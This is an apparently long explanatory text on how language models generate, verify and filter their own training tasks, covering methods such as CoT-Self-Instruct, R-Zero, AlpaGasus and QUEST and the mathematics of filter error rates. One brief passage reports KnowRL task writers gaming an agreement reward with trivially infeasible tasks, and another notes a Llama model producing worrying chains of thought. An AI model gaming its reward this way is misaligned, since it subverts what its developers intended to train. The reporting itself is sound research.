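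Yu and colleagues tested their method on verifiable tasks. Qwen3-4B wrote the tasks and the answers. They then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B-Base, the pretrained version of the same model, to solve the tasks, with the generated answers as the answer key. The scores are average accuracy on three maths tests and the science test GPQA Diamond, with each question run 16 times.

| Training data for Qwen3-4B-Base | Examples | Average accuracy |
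|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.1% |
| s1k (curated problems) | 893 | 44.6% |
| OpenMathReasoning (curated problems) | 10,000 | 47.5% |
| Self-Instruct, no reasoning | 5,000 | 42.7% |
| Self-Instruct tasks, answers written with reasoning | 5,000 | 49.5% |
| CoT-Self-Instruct | 5,000 | 53.0% |
| CoT-Self-Instruct, vote threshold of half | 4,034 | 55.1% |
| CoT-Self-Instruct, reward-model filter | 2,419 | 56.2% |
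| CoT-Self-Instruct, answer-consistency | 2,926 | 57.2% |
| CoT-Self-Instruct, answer-consistency, more tasks | 10,000 | 58.7% |

Reasoning about the answers raised accuracy by 6.8 points over plain Self-Instruct, and reasoning about the tasks as well added 3.5, for a total gain of 10.3. Filtering for answer consistency then added another 4.2 points and discarded about four in ten examples.

The filter helped much less with data written without reasoning. Only 646 of 5,000 plain Self-Instruct examples passed it, and the model trained on them scored 45.1%. In another variant, Qwen3-4B planned each task but solved it later in a separate step. Without filtering, this worked about as well as solving the problem while writing it (53.4% against 53.0%). Writing an answer with the task apparently helped mainly by making the answer-consistency check possible.

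Training on the generated data also gave higher accuracy than training on the same number of curated problems. Accuracy was 54.2% with 893 generated examples that had passed the answer-consistency check, and 44.6% with 893 curated problems from s1k. The s1k problems had served as the seed tasks, and their answers came from the much larger model DeepSeek-R1.

The vote threshold and answer-consistency used only Qwen3-4B, while the reward-model filter needed a separate model with 70 billion parameters. This filter is a version of RIP (Rejecting Instruction Preferences), which samples several responses to a task, scores them with a reward model, and judges the task by the lowest score. A very poor response may be a sign that the task is unclear. Despite using the larger model, the filter gave slightly worse results than answer-consistency.

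#### How much the model could teach itself

Yu and colleagues call this self-training, but Qwen3-4B had already been through instruction tuning and further training that Qwen3-4B-Base lacked, so its answers drew on skills that the policy model did not yet have. The appendix shows the effect on accuracy, which reached 53.6% when Qwen3-4B both planned the tasks and supplied the majority-vote answers, but 43.5% when Qwen3-4B-Base supplied the answers instead.

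When Qwen3-4B-Base wrote the tasks and voted on the answers itself, training raised its accuracy from 36.1% to 42.5%, or to 43.6% with a vote threshold. Planning the tasks first brought no gain in this setting, where the unfiltered result was 42.3%. The base model seems to have been too weak at reasoning for planning to help. The 57.2% result is good evidence that the method works when a well-trained model generates the data, but weak evidence that a base model can reach the same level alone.

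#### Open-ended requests

For requests without a single right answer, the team used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model wrote 64 responses to each task, and an outside reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored them. The team then trained Llama to prefer the higher-scoring responses. Two versions of GPT-4 judged the results on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, another test that compares responses. Before training, the model's average win rate was 27.1%.

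| Source of the tasks | No task filter | Reward-model filter |
|---|---|---|
| People (real requests to chatbots) | 46.8% | 50.7% |
| Self-Instruct | 47.4% | 49.1% |
| CoT-Self-Instruct, brief reasoning | 46.6% | 47.1% |
| CoT-Self-Instruct, full plan | 53.9% | 54.7% |

The full plan helped, but brief reasoning did not. For the filter, the researchers generated 32 tasks from each pair of seeds, scored the responses to each task, again with Athene-RM-8B, and kept the task whose worst response scored highest. Filtering helped the human-written requests most, and the researchers suggest that these were noisier to begin with. In a further experiment, Llama produced new responses throughout training and reached 67.1% with the filtered generated tasks, compared with 63.1% with unfiltered human requests.

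These results depended on an outside judge even where the table lists no filter, because Athene-RM-8B chose the responses that Llama learned from. Llama could write good requests by itself, but it had no check like answer-consistency for deciding which replies were good.

### Letting a program supply the answer

For some tasks, a program can produce the right answer, so the model's own habits no longer matter. Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, tested this in November 2026 with Qwen3-4B, which had to predict, without reasoning first, what Lua programs would print.

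1. Qwen3-4B reads a section of the Lua manual and writes short programs about it.
2. The Lua interpreter, the software that runs such programs, records what each one prints.
3. Qwen3-4B predicts the output of each program four times.
4. A program enters the training data if at least one of the four predictions is wrong.
5. The researcher trains a new set of added parameters on all the programs collected so far, with the interpreter's output as the answer.

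If the model predicts a program's output correctly with probability p, the program enters the data with probability 1 − p⁴. That is 94% when p is 0.5, 34% when p is 0.9 and 4% when p is 0.99. Programs that the model never gets right also enter. Accept-or-reject screening yields no training examples from such tasks, but here the interpreter supplies the correct answer.

Schröder ran three rounds, each with more programs than the last, and repeated the whole procedure four times with different random seeds. Average accuracy on a new exam of 2,340 programs was as follows.

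| Model | Training programs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 0 | 8.3% |
| Before training, majority vote of 4 | 0 | 8.1% |
| After round 1 | 300 | 8.7% |
| After round 2 | 900 | 13.8% |
| After round 3 | 2,100 | 16.7% |
| Trained once on programs from the original model | 2,100 | 14.6% |
| Before training, with reasoning switched on | 0 | At least 47.3% |

Voting among four attempts did not improve accuracy, but using correct answers from the interpreter roughly doubled it. Training once on 2,100 programs from the original model produced most of that gain, reaching 14.6%. Repeated rounds added another 2.1 points, which could be chance (95% interval −0.2 to 4.6).

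The experiment covers a narrow skill. The untrained model could already answer nearly half the exam when allowed to reason, so the training mostly taught it to give some of those answers without reasoning. Related experiments on software repositories and with a 27-billion-parameter agent showed no clear gain. An earlier exam had also exaggerated the benefit of the first round, because it consisted of programs that the untrained model had got wrong, and the model would probably have got some of those right on another try.

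The interpreter guarantees only that the recorded output is what the program prints. If the model turns the bread-roll problem into code and writes `math.floor(50 / 6)`, which rounds down, the interpreter correctly returns 8, but the answer to the problem is 9 bags.

*Absolute Zero* used the same kind of check for a wider set of tasks. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model write Python programs and inputs for them. Each program had to run without an error, avoid a list of packages that could damage the system, and give the same output when run twice. The model then practised predicting outputs, finding an input that gives a known output, and reconstructing a program from examples of what it does.

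The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on maths tests, although it had practised only on code. The checks covered only the answers, not the reasoning behind them. Zhao and colleagues report that a Llama model trained this way occasionally produced worrying chains of thought.

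### Training a model to propose suitable tasks

In most of these methods, the prompt alone shapes the tasks. Researchers can also train the model that writes the tasks by rewarding it for tasks with some measurable property. The reward then determines what kinds of tasks the model learns to write, including unintended ones.

#### Rewarding agreement

Kale and Dhami (2025) designed *KnowRL* to make models judge more consistently what they can and cannot do. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B wrote tasks they considered feasible or infeasible for themselves, then judged the feasibility of each task eight times. The reward was the share of judgments that matched the majority.

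Spot checks during training showed that the models increasingly wrote tasks that were too simple or needlessly complex. The models learned to use certain words and phrases that made agreement more likely. For example, a text-only model will judge a request to generate a video "infeasible" eight times, so the task earns the full reward without testing anything uncertain.

Kale and Dhami added filters to remove repetitive tasks, tasks with telltale words such as "image" and "video", and text to which the base model assigned a very low probability. With these filters, scores on an outside test of telling answerable from unanswerable questions rose from 56.1 to 63.1 for Llama and from 62.2 to 68.3 for Qwen. The drift is still a useful warning that agreement is easiest to get on tasks that teach the model little, though the evidence for it comes from spot checks, not a count.

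#### Rewarding difficulty

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, rewarded the opposite. They made two copies of a base model, one to write maths problems and one to solve them. The solver attempted each problem ten times, and the writer's reward was highest when half of the attempts gave the most common answer:

$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

where p̂ is the share of attempts that gave that answer. The writer lost some of this reward for problems similar to others in the same batch. The reason for aiming at half is that reinforcement learning needs attempts with different scores. For right-or-wrong scoring, the variance of the scores is p(1 − p), which is greatest when p is one half.

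The solver then trained on problems where three to seven of the ten attempts agreed. After three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base had gained about 6.5 points on maths tests. But p̂ measures agreement, and each problem's label is just the majority vote. If the solver's answers are split, the problem may be at the right level, or it may be ambiguous or have the wrong label. GPT-4o judged 79% of the labels correct in the first round and 63% in the third. In a separate check with Gemini, the figures were 71% and 49%. When a single model played both roles, they were 63% and 33%.

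In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), by contrast, a model voted on answers to an existing collection of questions, and its labels became more accurate from round to round. The labels in Huang and colleagues' experiment probably got worse because the writer kept producing harder problems.

*Absolute Zero* avoids this conflict by running code to establish the answer, so a low success rate means that the task is hard for the model, not that the answer key is wrong. The task writer's reward is zero if the solver always succeeds or always fails, and otherwise 1 minus the success rate, so rarely solved tasks receive the highest reward.

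#### Work in 2026

Several newer methods try to make difficulty a better guide. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) compares the two most common answers and drops a question if their vote shares are too close. An answer with 50% of the votes is more convincing when the runner-up has 10% rather than 45%. The rule makes labels more stable, but it would not drop the bread-roll problem, where the wrong answer leads by 70% to 30%.

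*Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) has several variants of the solver attempt each question and also rewards the task writer when the variants disagree. This could draw attention to a mistake that one variant makes every time, if the others do not make it. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) first verifies the problems, then keeps those that the model solves in one to seven of eight attempts.

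Repeated attempts are slow for long tasks, since a single attempt to repair software can take tens of minutes. Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, therefore measured difficulty once, on an initial collection of tasks. For maths and coding, they counted a task as useful if the solver succeeded in one to three of eight attempts. They then trained a small classifier to predict whether a task would be useful from the internal activity of a frozen copy of the task writer, and used the prediction as the reward.

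The share of coding tasks in the useful range rose from 10.1% to 20.0% for a 3-billion-parameter solver and from 5.3% to 12.6% for a 7-billion-parameter solver. For software repairs, the share rose from 9.8% to 19.6%, though the researchers made only three attempts per task and counted a task as useful if one or two succeeded. Training roughly doubled the share of useful tasks, but at least four in five still fell outside the range, so developers would have to generate many more tasks than they need.

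The task writer also tended to settle on a single topic that the classifier scored highly. Training several classifiers and using the lowest of their scores reduced this problem and kept most of the gain. For the maths problems, Wolf and colleagues still needed outside models to establish the answers. Two larger models each attempted every problem twice, and the researchers scored a problem only if all four answers agreed.

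Another way to prevent drift is to keep some human-written questions in the process. *D²Evo* (2026) selects real questions that are moderately difficult for the current solver and uses them as references for new ones. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) shows the task writer a few human-written examples and trains the solver on moderately difficult questions, both human-written and generated.

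Even an accurate measure of difficulty does not show that a task is worth learning. *Socratic-SWE* (2026), which trains coding agents, points out that many generated tasks are hard for irrelevant reasons, such as requiring specialised knowledge unrelated to the skills being trained. It instead rewards tasks that move the model's parameters in the same direction as improvement on a validation set. *CasePlay* (2026), which generates medical questions from case reports, adds a quality score for coherent reasoning and for answer options that are hard to tell apart by guessing. The model that answers the questions also assigns this score, so it may score reasoning highly even when it contains the model's own mistakes.

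## How a stronger model screens the data

A majority vote removes a model's occasional mistakes but not the ones it makes consistently. A stronger model may not make those same mistakes, so developers often have one read every example before it enters the training data. Developers differ in what they show the stronger model, what they ask it, and what they do with the examples it rejects.

### The steps of a screening stage

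Suppose the bread-roll problem arrives with its answer of 8 bags. A typical screening stage has six steps.

1. Cheap rules drop any example that has a missing part, the wrong format or a near-copy in the task pool. The bread-roll problem passes.
2. A program builds a prompt for the screening model. The prompt contains the task and the answer, and may add an answer key, a source text or the output of a test run.
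3. The prompt asks a question. This can be as simple as whether the answer is correct, or it can be a scoring guide with several criteria.
4. The screening model replies with a verdict, such as "accept", or with a score.
5. A program applies a rule to the reply, such as keeping every example that scores at least 4 out of 5.
6. Developers drop the rejected examples, have a model correct them, or have the policy model try again.

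In step 4, the score can be more accurate if the model explains its reasoning first. A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation written after the score can't affect it. A model that first works out how many rolls fit in 8 bags is more likely to notice the mistake. Reasoning models can do this work before they reply, whatever order the prompt asks for.

### AlpaGasus and the choice of threshold

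An early test of this procedure used the Alpaca data, whose tasks and answers came from text-davinci-003. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT the instruction, any input and the response from each of the 52,002 examples, and asked for an accuracy score from 0 to 5, followed by an explanation. They kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5, about 18% of the total, and trained LLaMA models on them with Alpaca's original settings.

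Three people then compared the 13-billion-parameter model with one trained on all the data, using 160 prompts from four test sets. By majority vote, the model trained on the filtered data won 63 comparisons, tied 64 and lost 33. It also did better than a model trained on 9,229 randomly chosen examples, so the gain came from the selection, not just from using less data. Filtering also cut the training time of the 7-billion-parameter version from 80 minutes to 14.

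The filtering had a cost, which shows in the scores on MMLU, the broad test of academic knowledge.

| Training data | Examples | MMLU, 7B model | MMLU, 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 9,229 | 36.93 | 44.98 |
| Scored at least 4.5 | 9,229 | 38.78 | 46.12 |
| All of Alpaca | 52,002 | 40.86 | 47.89 |

The filtered data gave better results than the random sample of the same size. But removing the discarded examples lowered the 7B model's score on knowledge questions by about two points, even though many of those examples were faulty. Ye and colleagues found that adding training data lowered knowledge scores, so the effect of quantity on knowledge seems to depend on the model and the data. On three other benchmarks, covering reasoning, reading and coding, the filtered data gave higher scores than the full set, always by less than one point.

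Chen and colleagues chose a threshold of 4.5 after looking at the distribution of scores. At that threshold, 18% of the collection passed. When they lowered it to 4.0, 75% passed, or about 39,000 examples. The model trained on those 39,000 examples beat the original Alpaca on two of the four test sets and had no advantage on the other two.

A stricter threshold is not always better, though, because it removes good examples along with bad ones, and at some point the loss outweighs the gain. Models trained on random subsets of 3,000 or 6,000 of the high-scoring examples did worse than the one trained on all 9,229. The most direct way to find the best threshold, and the one used here, is to train on the data from several thresholds and compare the resulting models.

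The share of examples rejected is also a poor estimate of the share that are wrong. Chen and colleagues applied the same prompt and threshold to Dolly, a collection of 15,000 examples written by employees of the software company Databricks. Only 2,996 passed, about 20%. It is unlikely that four in five of the human-written examples were wrong. ChatGPT probably gave many acceptable answers a 4, and the rule discarded them along with the errors.

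### Screening the task

A single score for the whole example does not show whether the task or the answer is at fault. If the bread-roll problem left out the number of rolls in a bag, no answer could be right, and asking for another would waste money. Many developers therefore first check that the task is answerable, clear and not trivial, and then judge the answer separately.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such checks in detail. Reflection collected several million verifiable tasks for reinforcement learning, some from public collections, some from vendors and some from its own models, and filtered them down to nearly one million. The filters for maths and science questions looked for several faults:

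- The question refers to a missing figure or passage, contradicts itself or has more than one reading.
- The answer is easy to guess, because the question is multiple choice, for example, or because the answer is a very common one, such as 0 or 1.
- A strong model does worse on the question than a weak one, which suggests that the answer key is wrong.
- The starting model often solves it with little reasoning.

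Some questions were sound but hard to grade. If the expected answer is 3.5 metres per second, a judge may accept 3.51 one time and reject it the next. Reflection had models rewrite such questions to state the units, the precision and any physical constants, so that correct reasoning would always lead to the expected answer.

Software tasks went through a stricter review. Each task included a description of the change to make, a reference solution and a set of tests. The screening model checked whether the description contained every requirement in the tests, whether the tests enforced the requested behaviour, and whether a trivial solution could pass them. It did not see the reference solution, because a model that has seen the solution may overlook a gap in the description. The model answered each question three times, and a single objection was enough to reject the task.

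This rule discards many sound tasks. If each call has an independent chance e of wrongly objecting to a sound task, the task passes all nine calls with probability (1 − e)⁹. At e = 3%, the rule discards about a quarter of the sound tasks. This loss matters less to a developer with several million candidates than to one with 10,000.

Reflection also used agents, which could run code, to look for evidence that a task was faulty. One agent tried to write a solution that satisfied the description but failed the tests, which would show that the tests required something the description didn't state. Another tried to write a wrong or incomplete solution that passed. A working counterexample is stronger evidence than a low score, because anyone can run it.

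In *Frontis-MA1* (2026), researchers at Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University put the cheap checks before the expensive ones. Their tasks ask an agent to build a machine-learning model from a dataset, mostly taken from the data-science site Kaggle. A program first confirms that the necessary files exist and that the scoring code runs. A screening model then reads the task description, the code that prepared the data, a few rows of the data, the file sizes and the result of the scoring test. It scores the task on five criteria:

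- whether the task is valid, or a trivial rule would solve it;
- whether there is enough data to train and test a model;
- whether the task makes real use of the original data;
- whether the difficulty is suitable;
- whether the data contain errors or leak the answers.

The model also gives each task one of three verdicts, "recommended", "conditional" or "not recommended". Only recommended tasks stay, which leaves 5,758 in the final collection. Rejecting "conditional" tasks serves the same purpose as setting a high score threshold, but the researchers do not have to interpret a score such as 4.2.

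#### Where QUEST lost its tasks

In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) report how many tasks remained after each filter. They trained agents that search the web and write answers with citations. To create an objective task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read web pages on a popular topic, extracted conditions that an answer must meet, arranged them in a scoring guide, and then wrote the question. GPT-5 turned the guide into a program that checks an answer against each condition.

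Each condition in the guide could appear only once, had to come from the question, and had to be either true or false. The guide could not require one specific answer where several would do. For example, it could not require Madison Square Garden if the question only asked for a major concert arena in New York.

| Stage | Objective tasks left | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 17,000 | 100% |
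| After GPT-5.2 refined the scoring guides | 8,737 | 51% |
| After Claude Sonnet 4.5 verified them | 6,230 | 37% |
| After removal of faulty checking programs | 5,934 | 35% |

Nearly all the losses came from the scoring guides rather than the programs that implemented them. Writing a task with a reliable way to grade it was evidently much harder than coding the grader.

Open-ended tasks, which ask for a report, passed screening more often than objective tasks (74% compared with 35%). Of 3,000 open-ended tasks, 2,856 had a valid format, 2,498 also passed a quality check, and 2,227 remained after tasks with low-scoring reference reports were removed. The open-ended tasks were not necessarily better. They all used the same four broad criteria, such as readability and insight, so there were fewer specific conditions to get wrong.

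### Scoring a task by its worst answer

A reward model can help to screen tasks even if it never looks for faults in them directly. RIP, the basis of the reward-model filter in the previous section, gives a task x the lowest reward score r among its K responses:

$$s(x) = \min_{1 \le k \le K} r(x, y_k)$$

An average could hide the single very bad response that may point to an unclear task.

The filter becomes stricter as the number of responses, K, increases. If each response has an independent chance q of reaching the threshold, the task passes with probability qᴷ. When q is 95%, a task passes 66% of the time with 8 responses but only 19% of the time with 32. A threshold chosen for one value of K is therefore too strict for a larger one.

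The score also doesn't distinguish unclear tasks from hard ones, since both can lead to poor responses. Strict filtering could therefore remove some of the tasks from which the policy model would learn most. A task may also pass when the policy model gives the same confident wrong answer every time, such as "8 bags", if the reward model scores the writing style of the answers highly.

RIP originally applied one threshold to every task. Yu and colleagues noticed that this changed the mix of topics, because reward scores are distributed differently in each topic. Suppose a collection has 1,000 requests for stories and 1,000 for code, all equally clear, but the reward model tends to give stories higher scores. If 70% of the story requests and 20% of the coding requests reach the threshold, the filtered data contain 700 story requests and 200 coding requests. This unintentionally raises the share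 of story requests from 50% to 78%.

To avoid this, Yu and colleagues compared only tasks that came from the same pair of seed tasks, and so from the same category. Keeping the best of 32 tasks from each pair preserves the researchers' chosen mix of topics, but it requires generating 160,000 tasks to obtain 5,000. The method also keeps one task from every group, even if all 32 are poor. A separate threshold for each topic would avoid that problem, but developers would need enough tasks in each topic to set the threshold sensibly.

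### Screening the answer

*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) used a scoring guide much like the one in AlpaGasus but with more criteria. LLM-jp is a Japanese project that develops language models in public. Its researchers had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, write new reasoning and answers for existing prompts at low, medium and high reasoning effort. They dropped answers in the wrong format and questions about the model itself. Then gpt-oss-120b rated each remaining answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality, and the researchers added only answers that scored 5 on every criterion to the training data.

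| Source of the prompts | Prompts | Kept, low effort | Kept, medium effort | Kept, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN (varied language tasks) | 105,120 | 71% | 79% | 91% |
| Nemotron (science and technology) | 100,000 | 64% | 81% | 90% |
| Nemotron (maths) | 50,000 | 54% | 72% | 63% |

After all three filters, 54 to 91% of these answers were left, so the quality scores alone must have let through at least that much. ChatGPT's scores kept only 18% of Alpaca, even though the threshold there was 4.5 on one criterion rather than perfect marks on five. Part of the difference is surely that gpt-oss-120b writes better answers than text-davinci-003 did. But a model may also give its own answers higher scores, and models use the scale differently, so a threshold that suits one screening model may be useless with another.

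Liu and colleagues chose their screening model partly for legal reasons. They excluded OpenAI's closed GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama from their data work because the terms of use either restrict training other models on the output or might conflict with releasing the results freely. Developers who plan to publish their models may therefore have to use a weaker screener.

#### Solving the problem again

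The screening model can solve the task itself and compare the results, instead of rating an answer. *Beam Model Technical Report* lists three ways to test an answer key. A model can review the answer, work it out afresh with tools such as a calculator, or be one of several independent solvers that must all agree. When the model works it out afresh, the proposed answer cannot influence the result. A reviewer who reads "50 ÷ 6 = 8.33, so the school receives 8 bags" may follow the division and miss the rounding.

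A mismatch with the answer key can have several causes. For science questions that it adapted from online forums, Reflection had a model solve each question several times, then compared the question, the key and the graded attempts in a separate step. If several attempts agreed on a different answer, the key was probably wrong. If the rejected attempts were reasonable under another reading, the question was ambiguous. If equivalent answers got different grades, the grader was unreliable. If none of these applied, the question was probably just hard, and worth keeping.

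#### Judging one step at a time

Accepting a long answer as a whole keeps its useless steps along with the useful ones, so *Frontis-MA1* screened each step separately. Its training data came from records of agents that had written a program and then repaired it over several attempts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro read each complete record, including the error messages and the final program, and kept a step only if later steps built on it and it contributed to the final solution. It dropped cosmetic edits and blind retries, but kept a failed first attempt if its main idea survived in the final program. This screening produced 9,014 training examples.

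### What happens to rejected examples

| Project | Screening model | Rule for keeping an example | Rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpaGasus | ChatGPT | Accuracy of at least 4.5 out of 5 | Dropped |
| QUEST | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with checking programs | Consistent scoring guide, then a high enough score for the answer | Tasks dropped if repair fails; failed answers retried |
| Beam (software tasks) | Several models and agents | No objection in any review | Repaired or dropped |
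| Frontis-MA1 (tasks) | A language model, after a test run | Verdict of "recommended" | Dropped |
| LLM-jp-4 | gpt-oss-120b | 5 out of 5 on all five criteria | Dropped, or conversation cut to its first exchange |

Dropping every task that fails a check is the simplest choice, but it loses many hard examples, so some developers try to repair tasks first. When Reflection's agents built command-line tasks, they revised each one for up to ten rounds and abandoned it if it still failed the quality checks.

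Xie and colleagues treated failed answers differently from failed tasks. Another agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, attempted each accepted task five times. An attempt at an objective task passed only if it met every condition in the guide. For an open-ended task, a judge scored the agent's report and a reference report, and the agent's score had to be at least 47.5% of the sum of the two, so its report could pass with a score about 10% lower than the reference's.

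If the agent failed an objective task, it could try up to three more times, with the detailed results of the check as a hint. The hint contained information from the scoring guide, so these retries were closer to correction than to ordinary second attempts. The agent never solved 864 of the objective tasks, and the researchers used these for reinforcement learning, which needs no example answer.

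### What the screening model needs to see

All of these procedures depend on the screening model noticing faults, and some faults can't be seen from the answer alone. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak of the company Hosho, October 2026) measured how much this matters by testing the same judges with and without the material that an answer was supposed to follow.

In one example, a user asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An assistant finds three passages and replies that they do not contain enough information to tell. The reply is cautious and well written, and its wording does not reveal that it is wrong. A judge that received only the reply found no fault with it in three separate runs. When the judge also received the passages, it detected that one of them gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

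The researchers used balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to catching errors and to leaving correct text alone:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{c + (1 - w)}{2}$$

Here c is the correct-pass rate, the share of correct examples that the judge lets through, and w is the wrong-pass rate, the share of wrong examples that it lets through. A judge that guesses scores 0.5. On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims with their source documents, three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but the cheapest judge with the source scored far higher than the most expensive one without it.

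Rearranging the formula gives c − w = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. The judges passed correct claims only 13 to 17 percentage points more often than wrong ones without the source, and 55 to 59 points more often with it. A judge that passes 90% of correct claims would therefore also pass 73 to 77% of wrong ones without the source, but only 31 to 35% with it.

#### How much to show, and in what form

In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% as many errors as one given the full text. Hiding the right document among ten irrelevant ones lowered the error detection rate by only 2 to 5 percentage points. A plausible but wrong document was much worse, raising false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Requiring the judge to cite a numbered source sentence for each complaint reduced false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88.

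Replacing the source with a reference answer is risky. When a judge assessed news summaries, which can be written in many acceptable ways, seeing the article made it more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. The judge presumably penalized harmless differences between the reference and the summary it was judging. A reference did help with questions that have a single answer, so an answer key is better suited to the bread-roll problem than to an essay task.

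A badly informed judge can also make answers worse when its comments guide a revision. On a test of following precise instructions, a model's first answers met 84% of the requirements, but only 70% after the model revised them using comments from a judge that had not seen the instructions. Telling the model to revise without any comments raised the score from 84% to 87%, and giving it an exact list of the failed requirements raised it to 90%. The damage was almost as great when the judge saw the user's request without the detailed requirements, which is a more likely mistake than hiding the whole task from a screening model.

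The measurements are more convincing than the theory behind them. Before running their experiments, Kumar and colleagues wrote down 37 predictions with 83 separately testable clauses. Of the 81 clauses they tested, only 32 met the standard they had set, though 50 were right about the direction of the effect.

#### Answers that come without sources

A policy model usually answers its own tasks without consulting a source, so the screening model receives only the task and the answer, as ChatGPT did in *AlpaGasus*. This matters little for the bread-roll problem, which contains all the information needed to solve it, so a stronger model can work out that the school needs nine bags. But if the policy model writes a short biography of a little-known composer, the screening model can compare it only with what it learned in training. A high accuracy score then means only that the screening model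 found no mistake, which is much weaker evidence than a successful check.

The exact figures from LLM-AggreFact may not carry over to such data. Its claims are about particular documents, many of which no model could have memorised, whereas a stronger model will detect many false statements about famous people or basic science. The stronger model's advantage should shrink for more obscure facts, which the policy model is also most likely to get wrong.

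Developers can give the screening model evidence to check answers against. If the generating model writes each task and answer from a document, they can store the relevant passage with the example and show it to the screening model. This adds little cost because a short extract is enough. They can also let the screening model search the web. Where neither is possible, a more expensive screening model is unlikely to make up for the missing evidence, and it may be safer to leave out tasks that depend on obscure facts.

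## When an imperfect filter is good enough

Every screening model accepts some wrong examples and rejects some right ones. The error rate of the filtered data depends on the error rate of the generated data and on how often the filter accepts wrong examples and right ones.

### What one pass of filtering does

Let p be the share of generated examples that are wrong, φ the correct-pass rate and ψ the wrong-pass rate (c and w in the formula for balanced accuracy). A share (1 − p)φ of all examples is right and passes, and a share pψ is wrong and passes. The residual error rate, or the share of wrong examples in the filtered data, is therefore

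$$\frac{p\psi}{p\psi + (1-p)\varphi}$$

Suppose a model generates 1,000 examples and 46% of them are faulty, as in Self-Instruct. A filter that keeps 90% of the good examples (φ = 0.9) and 20% of the faulty ones (ψ = 0.2) leaves 486 good examples and 92 faulty ones. About 16% of the remaining 578 examples are then faulty.

For a given p, purity depends only on ψ/φ, the pass rate for wrong examples divided by the pass rate for right ones. A filter that passes 45% of right examples and 10% of wrong ones gives data with the same error rate as one that passes 90% and 20%, but half as much of it. A stricter threshold lowers both pass rates, and purity rises only if ψ falls by a larger factor than φ. The pass rates in this table are invented to illustrate the usual tradeoff.

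| Threshold | φ | ψ | Kept out of 1,000 | Wrong among those kept | Examples to generate per 1,000 right ones kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 46% | 1,900 |
| Lenient | 0.98 | 0.5 | 759 | 30% | 1,900 |
| Standard | 0.9 | 0.2 | 578 | 16% | 2,100 |
| Strict | 0.6 | 0.05 | 347 | 7% | 3,100 |
| Very strict | 0.2 | 0.01 | 113 | 4% | 9,300 |

Moving from "strict" to "very strict" removes less than three percentage points of error and discards two-thirds of the right examples. Developers can generate more examples to replace the lost volume, but the filter will still tend to reject the same kinds. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that a judge without an answer key rejected 0.6% of the right answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. Filtered data can therefore contain few errors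 but still be too easy.

The survey also collects measured pass rates. Applied to 1,000 examples with the same 46% error rate, they would give these results:

| Filter | φ | ψ | Kept | Wrong among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program comparing maths answers with a key | 0.896 | 0 | 484 | 0% |
| Language model judging maths answers | 0.838 | 0.336 | 607 | 25% |
| Reward model for maths (AceMath-7B-RM) | 0.608 | 0.020 | 338 | 3% |

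The comparison program needs an answer key, which a newly generated task usually lacks. The reward model rarely passed wrong answers in its test, but those answers were artificially corrupted and may be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes.

### The point at which training fails

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how many errors a filter can leave before training on the data fails. In their idealised setting, each example is a point that belongs to one of two classes, such as two overlapping clouds. A generator labels the points and gets a share p of the labels wrong. A filter keeps some of the labelled points, and a simple classifier learns from those. As the number of examples grows without limit, the classifier's agreement with the best possible classifier goes to 100% if p is below

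$$p_\star = \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\varphi}$$

and to 0% if p is above it. With φ = 0.9 and ψ = 0.2, this breakdown point is about 0.82, so a generator that is wrong four times in five would still be good enough. Without a filter the breakdown point is 0.5, and with a perfect filter it is 1.

The condition can be rearranged as pψ < (1 − p)φ, which means that more right examples than wrong ones must pass the filter. At p = 0.82, the filter would keep 162 right examples and 164 wrong ones out of 1,000, so it would narrowly fail. With only two labels, right and wrong examples pull the classifier in opposite directions. With unlimited data, random variation averages out, so the classifier follows the larger group completely, even if that group is only slightly larger.

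The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- There are two labels, both equally common, so a wrong label is always the exact opposite of the right one.
- The filter decides on each example independently of the others.
- Points in the same class all resemble one another to about the same degree, so there are no unusual groups of examples on which errors could concentrate.
- The amount of data is unlimited.

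### Why real training degrades gradually

A language model's answers break all of these assumptions. The wrong answers to the bread-roll problem include 7, 8 and 10, and some of them come with useful working. Tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose that 70 of 100 rounding problems have wrong answers, and that the screening model often accepts this mistake, passing half of the wrong answers along with 90% of the right ones. The filtered data then contain 35 wrong rounding problems and 27 right ones, so the policy model learns to round down, even if right answers easily outnumber wrong ones in the collection as a whole. Different kinds of task reach their breakdown points at different overall error rates, so average performance declines gradually.

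Random variation also matters when data is limited. When Feng and colleagues simulated their two-class setting with a fairly weak filter, training on about 10,000 examples gave better results than training on more. Extra data presumably reduced random errors at first, until the filter's consistent errors became the main problem.

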